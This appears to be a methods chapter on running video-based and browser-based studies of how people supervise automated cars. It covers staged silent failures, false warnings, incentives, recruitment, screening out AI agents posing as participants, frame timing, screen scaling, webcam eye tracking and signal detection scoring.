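In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made a recording respond in a limited way when drivers took over. They drove a simulated car through a computer-generated town, recorded the view from its front camera, and played the frames back to 48 drivers in a moving simulator cabin. Turning the wheel more than 10 degrees or pushing the brake past 10% of its travel paused the playback. If the driver had taken over during a failure, the playback skipped the rest of it, as though the driver had avoided the collision. Otherwise, it resumed from where it had paused. The same could be done with real footage in a browser, although participants would learn from a skip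 that they were right to take over, which is feedback that few supervisors get.

Letting the video run on is the simplest choice, but the instructions should warn participants that the car will not respond.

Other studies cut the clip before anything happens and ask what comes next. Participants in the *Hazard Perception and Prediction test* knew that each clip would go black just as a hazard began to develop. This tests anticipation well, but it removes the hardest part of supervision, deciding whether there is a problem.

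### Clip length, displays, second tasks and pay

Clips of a few seconds let a researcher fit hundreds of trials into an hour, but participants don't know how the car was driving before each clip. Xiang and colleagues kept about 20 seconds of footage before each mishap, enough to see whether the car had already been wandering in its lane. In *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025), 42 people watched one video session of about 28 minutes and rated the risk with the number keys as they watched. The researchers capped the session at 30 minutes because they believed volunteers could stay focused that long. That is probably optimistic, since most of the decline in vigilance usually comes in the first 15 minutes. Hazards should not always come at the end of a clip, whatever its length, because people will learn to wait for them.

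A speed readout and an icon showing that the automation is on give participants information that a real supervisor would have. A drawn steering wheel and dashboard add less information and take up space on a laptop screen.

A second task gives participants something to look at other than the road. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers in a simulated automated car watched a variety show or the news and had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared, at random intervals of 20 to 100 seconds. A browser study could show a news video beside the road footage. At Level 2, this would be a study of misuse, because the driver is supposed to keep watching the road.

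Bonuses for correct interventions keep people interested, but they also influence how readily people press. Suppose a correct press earns 10 pence, a needless one costs 2 pence and doing nothing earns nothing. If the participant thinks the probability of a real problem is *p*, pressing is worthwhile when

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means whenever *p* is above one in six. If a needless press costs 10 pence, the threshold rises to one in two. The researcher has then set the participants' caution for them. *DriveStreamBench* paid its drivers the same however they performed, and that is the better choice for a study of how cautious people are.

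### Staging a silent failure

In a rendered simulator, the researcher can program the automation's mistake. George and colleagues had the automation follow a pre-recorded path along a country road, overtaking slower traffic at 50 km/h. At one point the path cut across a motorcyclist, as if the system had failed to detect the motorcycle. No alarm sounded, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver steered away. The 24 drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and controlled only the steering, since the speed was fixed.

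Each trial included two motorcycles, only one of which was in danger. The researchers varied that motorcycle's position in the traffic so that drivers could not learn where to expect the failure. They timed each reaction from the moment the automation began to steer towards the motorcycle, which is a more exact starting point than an annotator can identify in a dashcam video. Drivers reacted considerably sooner when they shared the steering with the automation continuously than when the automation steered alone until they applied enough force to the wheel.

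Each of the eight automated trials lasted less than two minutes and contained a failure. By the third or fourth, drivers must have been expecting a motorcycle. The reaction times are useful for comparing two ways of sharing the wheel, but they are a poor guide to how quickly a driver would react after a week without failures.

With a recording, the researcher has to find a suitable event or make one by editing. Near misses usually end with the filmed driver braking or swerving in time. Cutting the clip just before that reaction leaves the car heading for a crash, with no sign that it will brake or swerve. The cut has to come early enough to hide the reaction but late enough to give a competent supervisor time to act. Some clips have no such moment, and the researcher has to discard them.

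Owners' videos of real system errors suit the purpose better, but the researcher can't choose the weather, the road or how long the error takes to develop. Two clips of a car missing a red light may differ in so many ways that comparing them shows very little.

Researchers can also use the display to stage a silent failure. Wang and colleagues drew boxes around the objects that the automation had supposedly detected, or a line showing its planned path. For a silent failure, they left out the box around the hazard or drew the line straight through it. A researcher could do the same with ordinary dashcam footage by marking every road user except a woman stepping off the kerb, then ending the clip before the car brakes. This would test only whether people compare the display with the road, and real cars do not always provide such a clear clue.

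### Mistimed and false warnings

Many cars sometimes warn their drivers, and researchers may want to include those warnings in a study. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) tested how well drivers cope when warnings come at the wrong moment or for no reason. They showed real dashcam clips of one to five seconds on a large television in a laboratory, ending each clip just before the filmed driver's reaction became visible.

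In the first experiment, 46 drivers pressed an arrow key to show whether the hazard was on the left or right. Three quick beeps sounded either half a second before the hazard began, a quarter of a second before, at the same moment or a tenth of a second after, and some trials had no beeps. Drivers responded faster with beeps at any of the four times than without them, and earlier beeps led to faster responses. The average correct response came 77 milliseconds after hazard onset with the earliest beeps and 289 milliseconds after with beeps at onset. Responses this quick are possible only when people see the hazard coming. The earliest beeps also reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

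Every clip in that experiment contained a hazard, so the beeps were never false. In the second experiment, Song and Wolfe showed another 48 drivers a mix of clips, half of them safe. Drivers pressed one key if they saw a hazard and then indicated the side. The beeps were right on 80% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group responded to hazards faster with beeps than without.

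It was sensible for the 50% group to ignore the beeps, since they carried no information. Drivers in the other group also made no use of them, even though a beep meant an 80% chance of a hazard. Song and Wolfe suggest that 20 or more false alarms in a session may be too many for people to tolerate. That is plausible, but false alarms may not be the whole explanation, because the experiments also differed in hazard prevalence, and drivers in the second had to decide whether there was a hazard at all.

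In the most comparable conditions of the two experiments, the average response time rose from 0.28 to 1.67 seconds. Both experiments used the same equipment and footage from the same collection. The sixfold difference came from the design of the task, so there is reason to worry about applying reaction times from a video task to the road.

### Opinions and interventions

Many video studies of automated driving never ask participants to intervene. Flohr, Janetzko and colleagues (2020), in *Context-Based Interface Prototyping and Evaluation for (Shared) Autonomous Vehicles*, built a simulator from real video and sound to test displays for driverless shuttles. They filmed city traffic through the windscreen and side windows with three cheap action cameras, and projected the footage around a group of seats in an office. They recommend driving cautiously and strictly by the rules while filming,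 so that the driving looks automated.

Nine design professionals took a 20-minute ride and rated its realism slightly below the middle of a standard scale. After the team added sounds such as closing doors, 31 other people took two 14-minute rides, one of them with an actor who boarded as a fellow passenger. Participants rated the ride's realism at 4.23 out of 5 with the actor and 3.81 without, but scores on the standard questionnaire did not reliably differ, and motion-sickness scores were slightly higher with the actor. Flohr and colleagues advise against using an actor. Three participants said their bodies wanted to move with the car, which is encouraging for anyone using real footage. But the passengers had no controls and no duty to watch, so we can't tell from the study how they would have supervised the car.

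An Australian online experiment, *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024), came closer to supervision. Its 394 participants monitored an automated car in six videos of 10 to 15 seconds. They saw either no display, a line showing the car's intended path, or the line plus transparent blue boxes around road users who might be involved in a crash. With the line, participants reported less stress and were more willing to use automated cars, and they considered the display useful. Adding the boxes also raised the ratings of usefulness and willingness. These results are all opinions, so they don't show whether a calming display helps people spot errors or makes them think they don't need to look.

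*Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar online studies, with 76 and 22 people. In the second, participants uploaded videos of scenes they thought would be difficult for an automated car, and a website coloured in the pedestrians and vehicles it detected. Participants rated their situation awareness higher with the colouring, but their trust did not change significantly. Viewers in the first study were told, on the survey site *Assessing Automated Vehicle Capabilities*, to pay special attention to the visualizations, which is reasonable for judging a display but would distract a supervisor.

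Ratings are easy to collect in large numbers. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) uses 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who scored the risk in each clip from 0 to 10. Such ratings could help a researcher choose clips that range from calm to alarming.

However, ratings are a poor substitute for interventions, as simulator studies show. Wang and colleagues found that showing both the detected objects and the planned path raised trust by about 21 points compared with no display, on a scale where the average was 46. But the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully, although the analysis suggested an indirect effect through situation awareness. With only 12 drivers per display, the study could have missed a modest benefit. George and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation,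 that slower reactions went with higher ratings of control.

Interventions can also reveal when people step in but shouldn't, which questions about trust may miss. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions in an automated vehicle.

### A specimen 40-minute session

The protocol below is for a browser study of whether people notice one silent failure during a mostly uneventful drive. It combines methods from the studies above, but nobody has tested it as a whole, so a pilot with about 20 people should come first.

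| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Consent, questions about driving experience, screen check |
| 4–7 | Instructions and three questions to check understanding |
| 7–11 | Six practice clips with feedback |
| 11–31 | Supervised drive with one silent failure and no feedback |
| 31–36 | Questions about the drive |
| 36–40 | Debriefing |

The instructions could read:

> You will watch recordings of cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves. The arrow shows the car's planned route. Imagine that you are in the driver's seat and responsible for the car at all times. The car usually drives well, but it can make mistakes and may not warn you. Press the space bar as soon as you would brake or take the wheel yourself. If something looks risky but you would let the car handle it, do not press. You can press as often as you like, but the recording will not respond. Your pay does not depend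 on when or how often you press.

**Practice.** Two of the six practice clips show ordinary driving, and two show hazards that the car handles well. In the fifth, another driver pulls out and the clip ends before the car responds. The sixth shows the car drifting out of its lane. Wang and colleagues also included one practice failure. Including a failure makes participants more alert, but without one some will not realize that the car itself can be at fault.

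The 20-minute drive consists of ten segments from owners' videos of one car model with the self-driving software on, all cropped the same way and without sound. In one segment, the car fails to slow for a red light, and the picture fades to black just before the owner takes over. Every other segment ends with the same fade, after 100 to 140 seconds, so the fade doesn't reveal which segment contains the failure. The car stops properly at three or more other red lights during the drive. Presses as it approaches those lights show how many people would have pressed even without a failure.

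Half the participants see the failure in the second segment and half in the ninth. Because each person contributes only one failure, the study needs many participants. With 200 participants and a miss rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The margin for the difference between the early and late groups is about 13 points, so a study mainly about fatigue would need several times as many participants.

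**Questions.** Participants first describe, without prompting, anything the car did wrong. They then watch the five seconds before each of their first four presses and say why they pressed. After that, they rate their trust in the car. They also say who or what they thought was driving, whether they recognized any of the videos, and whether they did anything else during the drive. The researcher should promise that honest answers will not affect participants' pay.

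**Debriefing.** The researcher explains the purpose of the study, shows the failure again and tells participants that the owner stopped safely. If any of the footage showed a person driving, the researcher should disclose this and let participants withdraw their data. The researcher should also explain that the failure was chosen deliberately, so one mistake in 20 minutes does not show how often these cars go wrong. Participants who own such a car should be told that pressing a space bar in time does not mean they would stop the car in time.

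## Running the study in a browser and recording gaze

In a browser study, participants use their own computers at home, so no researcher can see whether the video stutters or a participant is holding a phone. The web page has to record these problems, and the researcher has to decide in advance how to handle them.

### Recruiting drivers

Most researchers find participants through a paid panel such as Prolific, which lets them invite only people with certain characteristics. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), a study of trust in automated cars, used Prolific's filters to recruit 206 English speakers with a driving licence. They were aged 20 to 73, and two-thirds drove every day. For their laboratory study, Wang and colleagues required drivers to have held a licence for at least two years, to have driven at least 5,000 km in the past year, and to own or know about cars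 with driving automation. The mileage rule is worth copying because many people with a licence hardly drive. Unless the study is about owners of automated cars, it is probably better to record experience with automation than to require it.

Prolific's *High quality data that you can trust* lists checks on participants' identity and location, but neither check shows whether someone drives. People who want the work also have a reason to claim a licence. In *Mission Possible*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend recruiting broadly for a baseline study and then inviting only the people who gave good data. The baseline study can ask about driving, among other things, before participants know that a licence matters. This method has a drawback for research on supervision because it selects conscientious people, who may watch the road more carefully than the average owner.

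Participants should also be familiar with the kind of road in the footage. For *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) recruited participants worldwide through Prolific, and only 28 of the 504 whose country was known lived in North America. Viewers elsewhere may not know that American drivers can often turn right at a red light, and may press the key when the car does so.

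*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checked that participants understood the instructions by describing one SAE level and asking them to identify it. Someone can answer correctly without understanding what a supervisor has to do. A question about a scene works better, such as "The car is approaching a red light and is not slowing down. Who has to brake?" People who get it wrong can reread the instructions and try once more. Those who fail twice should leave the study and be paid for their time.

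### Software posing as participants

AI agents can now complete online studies on their own. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine of them through a survey 40 times each. Three ran on a local computer and cost only the electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. Two commercial agents could be detected because they pasted text on every run, but the local agents never pasted. Written answers separated agents from people best, which is another reason to keep the open question about what the car did wrong.

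Video is harder for some agents. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive AI models on ten browser experiments. On a task with moving dots, the models worked from single screenshots, which contain no motion, and took about twelve times as long as people to respond. A more capable model, run once on each experiment, was better at finishing them, so this weakness may not last.

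An agent this slow would press late or not at all in a supervision task, but a bored human might do the same, so the researcher has to screen for agents before the drive begins. The Survey Data Quality Lab, which builds on the work of Celebi and colleagues, asks people to type four numbers that appear one after another in a short video. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check in the original research, compared with 17% of agents. This kind of check also confirms that video plays properly on the participant's computer.

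### Leaving the tab, and whom to exclude

A web page can log when a participant switches to another tab or clicks on another window, and when they return. It cannot detect when they look at a phone or a television. In *How to Maintain Data Quality When You Can't See Your Participants*, the Association for Psychological Science warns about "multiscreening", such as checking social media during the experiment.

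Inattention is part of what a researcher studying supervision wants to measure, because drivers get distracted too, although it spoils the data in most other experiments. Suppose 60 of 200 participants miss a failure, and 20 of those 60 had another tab open at the time. The miss rate is 30% with everyone included and 22% without those 20. The researcher should plan to report both, since the first rate includes misses by people who had switched tabs and the second leaves them out. Pausing the video and telling people to come back would instead measure how well people supervise when the car keeps reminding them to watch.

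Exclusion rules can remove a lot of people. *Just Be Human* (2026) recruited 1,000 people through Prolific for an online experiment and excluded 86. Of these, 29 failed an attention check, 10 left no answers, 3 submitted incomplete surveys, 1 finished in under 90 seconds and 43 took longer than 15 minutes. The upper time limit thus accounted for half the exclusions. Researchers who set such a limit after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, pick the one that gives the more interesting answer. Posting the rules on a public registry before collecting data prevents this.

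For the 40-minute session in the previous section, reasonable grounds for exclusion would be:

- failing the video check, or failing the comprehension questions twice;
- not pressing in either practice clip that calls for a takeover, even after a second try;
- a freeze of more than half a second in the segment with the failure;
- recognizing the video that contains the failure.

Never pressing during the drive should not be a reason to exclude a participant. Someone who never presses has missed the failure, and removing such people would make supervisors look better than they are. Lau and Kasneci (2026), in *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?*, cite advice to recruit about 20% more people than the study needs.

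### Consent

Some webcam eye trackers keep only the screen coordinates of the participant's gaze, while others also keep the webcam frames, which show the participant's face, the room and anyone who walks through it. Lau and Kasneci told their participants that "no video or audio recordings are stored, only gaze data are processed." Belopolsky and Perdreau's tracker also recorded the webcam frames, and their company carried out a data protection impact assessment under European law. The consent page should state what leaves the participant's computer, who receives it and when they will delete it.

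It makes sense to ask for webcam access separately and let people who refuse do the study without it. A camera may make people watch more carefully, as an experimenter in the laboratory would. If the budget allows, testing a random half of the participants without a webcam would show how large that effect is.

Participants also need to know, before they agree to take part, that the clips show dangerous driving. The advertisement on the panel could read, "Some clips show near-misses. You will not see anyone being hurt." People who have been in a serious crash can then decline without explaining why. A stop button should stay on the screen, and participants who use it should still be paid. The warning will make participants more watchful, but surprising them with a crash would be worse.

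### Buffering, lost frames and slow keyboards

If the connection is too slow, the video freezes while more of it loads. Gorilla, a platform for online experiments, avoids this by downloading the material before the task starts. At 5 megabits a second of video, a 20-minute drive is 750 megabytes, which is a lot to download at once over a home connection. A two-minute segment is 75 megabytes, and the page can download the next segment while the current one plays.

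A slow computer may also skip frames. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car moves 46 cm per frame, so losing one frame hardly matters, but losing half a second of frames makes the car appear to jump about seven metres.

Browsers now have a function that lets the page log each frame. web.dev's *Perform efficient per-video-frame operations* (2023) describes it under the name requestVideoFrameCallback. Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari all support it in recent versions. For every frame, the page should save three values:

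- *mediaTime*, the frame's position in the recording. A jump of more than one frame's length points to lost frames.
- *expectedDisplayTime*, the clock time at which the browser expects the frame to be visible. A long gap points to a freeze.
- *presentedFrames*, a running count. If it rises by more than one between log entries, the log itself has missed a frame.

The response time is then

response time = clock time of the key press − *expectedDisplayTime* of the onset frame.

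Suppose a child steps out 8.4 seconds into a clip, the video has already frozen for 0.6 seconds, and the participant presses one second after the child appears. The press comes 10.0 seconds after the clip started, so a researcher who subtracts 8.4 will get a reaction time of 1.6 seconds. The frame log gives the correct time, 1.0 seconds. The logged time can be off by one screen refresh, about 16 milliseconds on an ordinary display, and web.dev stresses that browsers offer no strict guarantee.

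Keyboards add a larger delay. Monen, Shkaravska and colleagues (2025), in *Timing precision of the Individual Differences in Dutch Language Skills*, attached light sensors to two laptops and used a device to trigger the space bar at known times. The improved version of their software kept pictures on the screen for the intended time to within 7 milliseconds on average. Sounds started about 26 milliseconds late. The software logged key presses 84 to 116 milliseconds late on average, depending on the task, with a standard deviation of 7 to 17 milliseconds. Monen and colleagues quote average delays of 71 to 87 milliseconds for other platforms, and *The timing mega-study* cites lags of 50 to 70 milliseconds for most touchscreens and keyboards in another team's tests.

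Two laptops cannot represent all the equipment people have at home, but the results suggest fairly clearly that the delay is sizeable and, on any one machine, steady. It therefore mostly cancels out when a researcher compares the same person early and late in a session, but not when the comparison is with a real car or between groups who own different computers. The delay matters most for very fast responses. For example, a home keyboard could have doubled the 77-millisecond average that Song and Wolfe recorded with their earliest beeps.

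### Screen size

A car ahead looks larger as the gap closes, and this growth is one of the main signs that the supervisor's own car is not slowing down. A car of width *w* at distance *d* fills an angle of about *w*/*d* at the eye. If the supervisor approaches it at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of

*wv* / *d*².

Hoffmann and Mortimer (1996), in *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles*, found that people could judge how fast they were closing on a car only when this rate exceeded about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.8 m wide and an approach at 20 m/s, the rate reaches that threshold at

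*d* = √(1.8 × 20 / 0.003) ≈ 110 m,

or 5.5 seconds before contact.

On a laptop, the picture usually fills a much smaller angle than the real scene did. If it appears at one third of its natural angle, the rate of growth also falls to a third, and the approach becomes visible only at 63 m, or 3.2 seconds before contact. The smaller picture alone delays the moment when the participant can see the approach by 2.3 seconds.

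Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer (2014) note in *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity* that reconstructions of real crashes suggest a threshold about ten times larger, but they defend the lower value as the true limit of perception. Drivers in crashes may have been looking elsewhere, or may have needed more than a barely visible change before they acted. With either threshold, showing the picture at one third of its natural angle cuts the available time by about 42%.

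| Picture, relative to its natural angle | Approach visible at 0.003 rad/s | Approach visible at 0.03 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 110 m, 5.5 s | 35 m, 1.7 s |
| Two thirds | 89 m, 4.5 s | 28 m, 1.4 s |
| One third | 63 m, 3.2 s | 20 m, 1.0 s |

These figures cover only visual growth. Brake lights or a queue at a junction can alert a supervisor sooner, although they are also harder to see in a small picture.

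For an ordinary lens, the scale near the centre of the picture is

*m* = *W* / (2*D* tan(*F*/2)),

where *W* is the width of the picture on the screen, *D* is the viewing distance and *F* is the camera's horizontal field of view. A camera with a 74-degree view gives a scale of one third when the picture is 30 cm wide and the viewer sits 60 cm away. On a monitor twice as wide, the scale is two thirds. At the lower threshold, the person with the monitor can see the approach 1.3 seconds before an equally attentive person with a laptop. In Belopolsky and Perdreau's sample, 429 people used a laptop screen and 64 used an external monitor, so a typical study will include both.

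The remedy is to show everyone the clip at the same width in centimetres. Belopolsky and Perdreau asked participants to match a rectangle on the screen to a standard identity card, which is 85.6 mm wide, and used the match to calculate the screen's pixel size. They also checked the browser's zoom and switched to full screen. Viewing distance is harder to control without a headset or a chin rest, and leaning in from 60 to 45 cm makes the picture appear a third larger.

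Researchers can sometimes show objects at their natural size. *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, a laboratory version of a test-track experiment, showed the back of a car at the size it would have from 20 or 40 m away. This works for a single car, but a 30 cm screen would fit only 28 degrees of a road scene at natural size, cutting off the pavements where pedestrians wait to cross.

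### How accurate webcam eye tracking is

WebGazer, the most widely used webcam eye tracker, is free software that finds the eyes in the camera picture. To calibrate it, the participant clicks on or looks at a series of points, which the software uses to match the appearance of the eyes to parts of the screen. Belopolsky and Perdreau tested it on 101 people at home. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.51 cm just after calibration and 6.18 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads.

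Their own tracker, Chiasm, did better, with errors of 2.39 cm and 3.77 cm in a sample of 505, though it was less accurate for people with glasses. Belopolsky and Perdreau founded the company that makes Chiasm and own shares in it, so an independent test would be useful.

Lau and Kasneci reviewed 40 studies and found that webcam gaze estimates were typically off by 3 to 4.5 degrees, or about 3 to 5 cm at a viewing distance of 60 cm. Webcam studies reproduced well-known effects, but at 40 to 60% of their size in the laboratory and 200 to 700 milliseconds later. The estimates also tend to drift towards the middle of the screen. In driving footage the road ahead is also in the middle, so someone looking at the pavement may appear to be watching the road.

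Gaze data may also get worse as a session goes on. Among Lau and Kasneci's own 205 participants, longer sessions went with lower data quality. In their statistical model, an average participant had an even chance of a poor grade at 137 seconds, though they warn against using that as a general limit. Interruptions may explain some of the link, since they can both lengthen a session and spoil its data. Even so, one calibration is not enough to rely on for a 20-minute drive. Full recalibration every two minutes would wake people up and ruin a study of fatigue. It would be less disruptive to show a single dot for a couple of seconds during the fade between segments and measure how far the gaze estimates have moved.

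### The Durham experiment

Anderson and colleagues ran into these limits when they tried to improve hazard-detection software with gaze data from webcams. They worried that the software might learn shortcuts, such as flagging everything that moves, and hoped the gaze data would help it pick out real hazards.

The 388 Durham clips included rain, snow, dusk and glare. The 40 participants completed 746 sessions between January 2025 and January 2026, while WebGazer recorded 137,663 gaze samples. For the first 511 sessions, participants calibrated WebGazer by clicking five times on each of nine points (45 clicks). For the other 235 sessions, from October 2025, they clicked 40 times on each of 11 points (440 clicks).

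Anderson and colleagues then processed the data in four steps.

1. They converted gaze positions from screens of different sizes to one common size, and flagged sessions in which under a quarter of the gaze points fell on the video.
2. They kept only the last 15 seconds of each session, to remove the time when the video was still loading. A frame log would have made this guess unnecessary.
3. They moved the start of each marked hazard earlier, by 50 to 300 milliseconds depending on the participant, to allow for reaction time. Eight people had not given full personal details, and for them the correction was 70 milliseconds. That is less than the keyboard delay alone in Monen and colleagues' tests.
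4. They calculated the speed, direction and spread of the gaze at each sample, along with the time to the nearest key press.

They trained models to predict hazards from the video alone and from the video plus gaze, repeating each comparison on five random splits of the clips. Each score below is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen hazardous moment as more hazardous than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. A random forest combines many simple decision trees, and a transformer is a neural network that can process a sequence over time.

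| Model and calibration | Video only | Video and gaze | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 45 clicks | 0.634 | 0.635 | 0.919 |
| Random forest, 440 clicks | 0.579 | 0.581 | 0.578 |
| Transformer, 440 clicks | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Gaze made no reliable difference in any of the three experiments. Anderson and colleagues attributed this to the eye tracker's imprecision. They measured 3,959 cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and other objects in frames that participants had marked as hazardous, and found a median width of 36 pixels. They put the gaze error at 196 pixels, more than five times that width, and concluded that linking a glance to an object was "physically impossible".

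Anderson and colleagues took the figure of 196 pixels from earlier work on WebGazer, not from the Durham participants. That work reported errors of about 130 to 257 pixels, and they never measured the error on their own platform. The figure is still plausible. On a laptop screen 30 cm and 1,512 pixels wide, the 4.51 cm error that Belopolsky and Perdreau measured is about 227 pixels. Even Chiasm's error of 2.39 cm would be 120 pixels, over three times the width of the median object.

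The object widths are less convincing because most of the roughly eight objects per frame were presumably background traffic, not the hazard. A van pulling out just ahead is far wider than 36 pixels.

Other factors may also have hidden a benefit from gaze data. The random forests received nine gaze measurements among more than 6,000 numbers describing the video, and could easily have made little use of them. With only five splits, the transformer's result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.04 to a gain of about 0.06. If each session supplied 15 seconds of data, the two calibration periods also differed in sampling rate, with about 6 samples a second in the first and 26 in the second. The experiment gives good grounds for not relying on WebGazer to identify which object someone saw, but it does not show that gaze is useless for predicting hazards.

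Coarse gaze data can still show whether someone is facing the screen, and probably whether they are looking at the far left or the far right. If a news video plays beside the road footage, with a wide gap between them, webcam data should show which one a participant is watching. Averaging over 25 viewers per clip reduces the random error to a fifth, although the drift towards the middle remains. The Durham clips had far too few viewings to average this way. To find out whether one supervisor looked at the pedestrian or at the parked car next to her, a researcher needs a laboratory eye tracker, which is typically accurate to within a degree.

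## Scoring attention from responses, gaze and questions

Researchers cannot record attention directly, so they infer how well someone was watching from key presses, ratings, gaze positions and answers to questions, each of which misses something different.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Key press | The viewer would have stepped in | What the viewer noticed, and whether they would have steered or braked correctly |
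| Response time | How soon the viewer decided | Everyone who never pressed |
| Risk rating | How dangerous the scene looked | Whether the viewer would have taken over |
| Gaze | Where the eyes were pointing | Whether the viewer took in what was there |
| Questions after a frozen scene | What the viewer remembers of the traffic | Knowledge that the viewer used and then forgot |
| Report of mind wandering | Whether the viewer's thoughts were on the drive | Lapses that the viewer didn't notice or won't admit |

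### Separating skill from caution

Suppose Anna and Ben watch the same clips. Anna presses the key in 90% of the clips with a hazard (her hit rate) and 10% of the clips without one (her false-alarm rate). Ben's hit rate is 70% and his false-alarm rate is 2%. Anna catches more hazards, but she also presses more often when nothing is wrong.

Signal detection theory treats each clip as giving the viewer some amount of evidence of a hazard. Clips with hazards give more on average, but the amounts overlap, and the viewer presses when the evidence passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them:

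*d′* = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

*c* = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 10% | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | 0 |
| Ben | 70% | 2% | 0.52 + 2.05 = 2.58 | 0.76 |

Ben misses three times as many hazards as Anna, but he tells hazards from safe scenes as well as she does. He needs more evidence before he presses, so training him to recognize hazards would probably help less than persuading him to step in sooner. He is still likely to be the less safe of the two, because missing a hazard on the road usually does far more harm than braking needlessly.

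Samara (2026) explains in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* that the percentage of correct answers can't separate skill from caution and also changes with hazard prevalence. If half the clips contain a hazard, Anna is right 90% of the time and Ben 84%. If only one clip in twenty does, Anna is still right 90% of the time, but Ben's score rises to 97%, even though neither of them has changed.

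The formulas give no finite sensitivity when someone catches every hazard or never raises a false alarm, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common correction, which *Investigating the role of the foveal cortex in peripheral object discrimination* applies to a laboratory vision task, adds half a press to the count and one clip to the total. A perfect score then gives a sensitivity of 3.96 with 20 clips of each kind, but 2.77 with five of each. Corrected scores are therefore comparable only between people who saw the same number of clips.

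The formulas also assume that the evidence varies as much among clips with hazards as among clips without them. That is doubtful when the hazards range from a paper bag to a moose. Researchers can test this assumption by asking viewers how sure they were of each answer.

### One key, 800 viewers

*Risk perception* (Bazilinskyy, Eisma and colleagues, 2020), a study from Delft University of Technology, shows that key presses are hard to interpret when there is no known right answer. It used 16 one-minute dashcam videos from India, Venezuela, the United States and Western Europe. Online participants pressed a key whenever the situation felt risky, even slightly. The analysis included 800 of the 1,237 participants.

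Viewers from India pressed less than most others when a vehicle was standing still on an Indian highway. They may have seen it as clearly as everyone else but thought it unremarkable. Viewers from Venezuela responded more than others to inconspicuous roadworks in a Venezuelan city, which looks more like skill at detecting hazards. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot formally separate the ability to detect a hazard from the tendency to respond, and that four videos per region is a small number.

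They recommend adding a test in which the video stops and viewers say what will happen next. Ventsislavova and colleagues used both tests in 2019. Drivers in China responded to 70% of hazards, compared with 80% in Spain and 85% in the UK, but all three groups predicted what came next equally well. The Chinese drivers apparently saw the hazards but had a higher threshold for reporting them.

### False alarms in a continuous drive

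False alarms are easy to count with separate clips, but a 20-minute drive has no separate safe trials, so the researcher has to decide what counts as an opportunity for a false alarm. In *Human factors of monitoring driving automation*, Cabrall (2019) reviewed driving studies of vigilance and found no agreed definition of the signal, the noise or the required response.

One solution is to cut the uneventful driving into windows as long as the hazard window. Random taps are more likely to count as hits when the hazard window is longer. Someone who taps the key at random four times a minute has an 18% chance of hitting a three-second window and a 49% chance of hitting a ten-second one.

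Matched events are better than arbitrary windows for measuring false alarms. In the 40-minute session described earlier, presses at the red lights where the car stops properly give a false-alarm rate specific to red lights, which is more informative than the rate on an empty road.

### Whether the press came in time

A press can be correct and still come too late. For a stationary obstacle first visible at distance *d*, a car travelling at speed *v* that can brake at rate *a* leaves the supervisor

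*t* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

before braking must begin. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with braking of 8 m/s² on a dry road, the car needs 12.1 m to stop. If the obstacle comes into view at 30 m, the car can travel another 17.9 m first, which takes 1.29 seconds.

That is the deadline for the brakes, not for the space bar. A participant's finger is already resting on the key, while a supervisor's foot may be flat on the floor and has to lift, cross to the pedal and push. Suppose this takes 0.4 seconds. The supervisor then has 0.89 seconds to notice the obstacle and decide. The keyboard delay works in the other direction, because the computer logs a press roughly 0.1 seconds after it happens:

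logged response time − keyboard delay + foot movement ≤ *t*

A viewer with a logged time of 1.1 seconds appears to have beaten the deadline by almost 0.2 seconds. With both corrections, the brakes would come on at 1.4 seconds and the car would hit the obstacle at about 18 km/h.

The result depends heavily on the values assumed for grip and foot movement time, so it makes sense to report the share of viewers who would have stopped in time under several of them. On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 m/s², the car needs 19.3 m to stop, and the supervisor has 0.77 seconds to react, including the foot movement. Simulator studies have found average takeover times as short as one second in urgent situations, but those drivers were responding to a request from the car. Someone who has to notice the problem unaided will probably need longer.

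Average response times also exclude viewers who never press. If fatigue makes the slowest viewers miss the hazard, the average among the rest may improve. Plotting the share of all viewers who have pressed by each moment avoids this problem, because those who missed the hazard stay in the total.

### Risk ratings

Viewers can rate risk once after each clip or continuously, with a slider or the number keys. Continuous ratings show unease building before anyone would intervene. They also give people something to do, so they are a poor choice for studying boredom.

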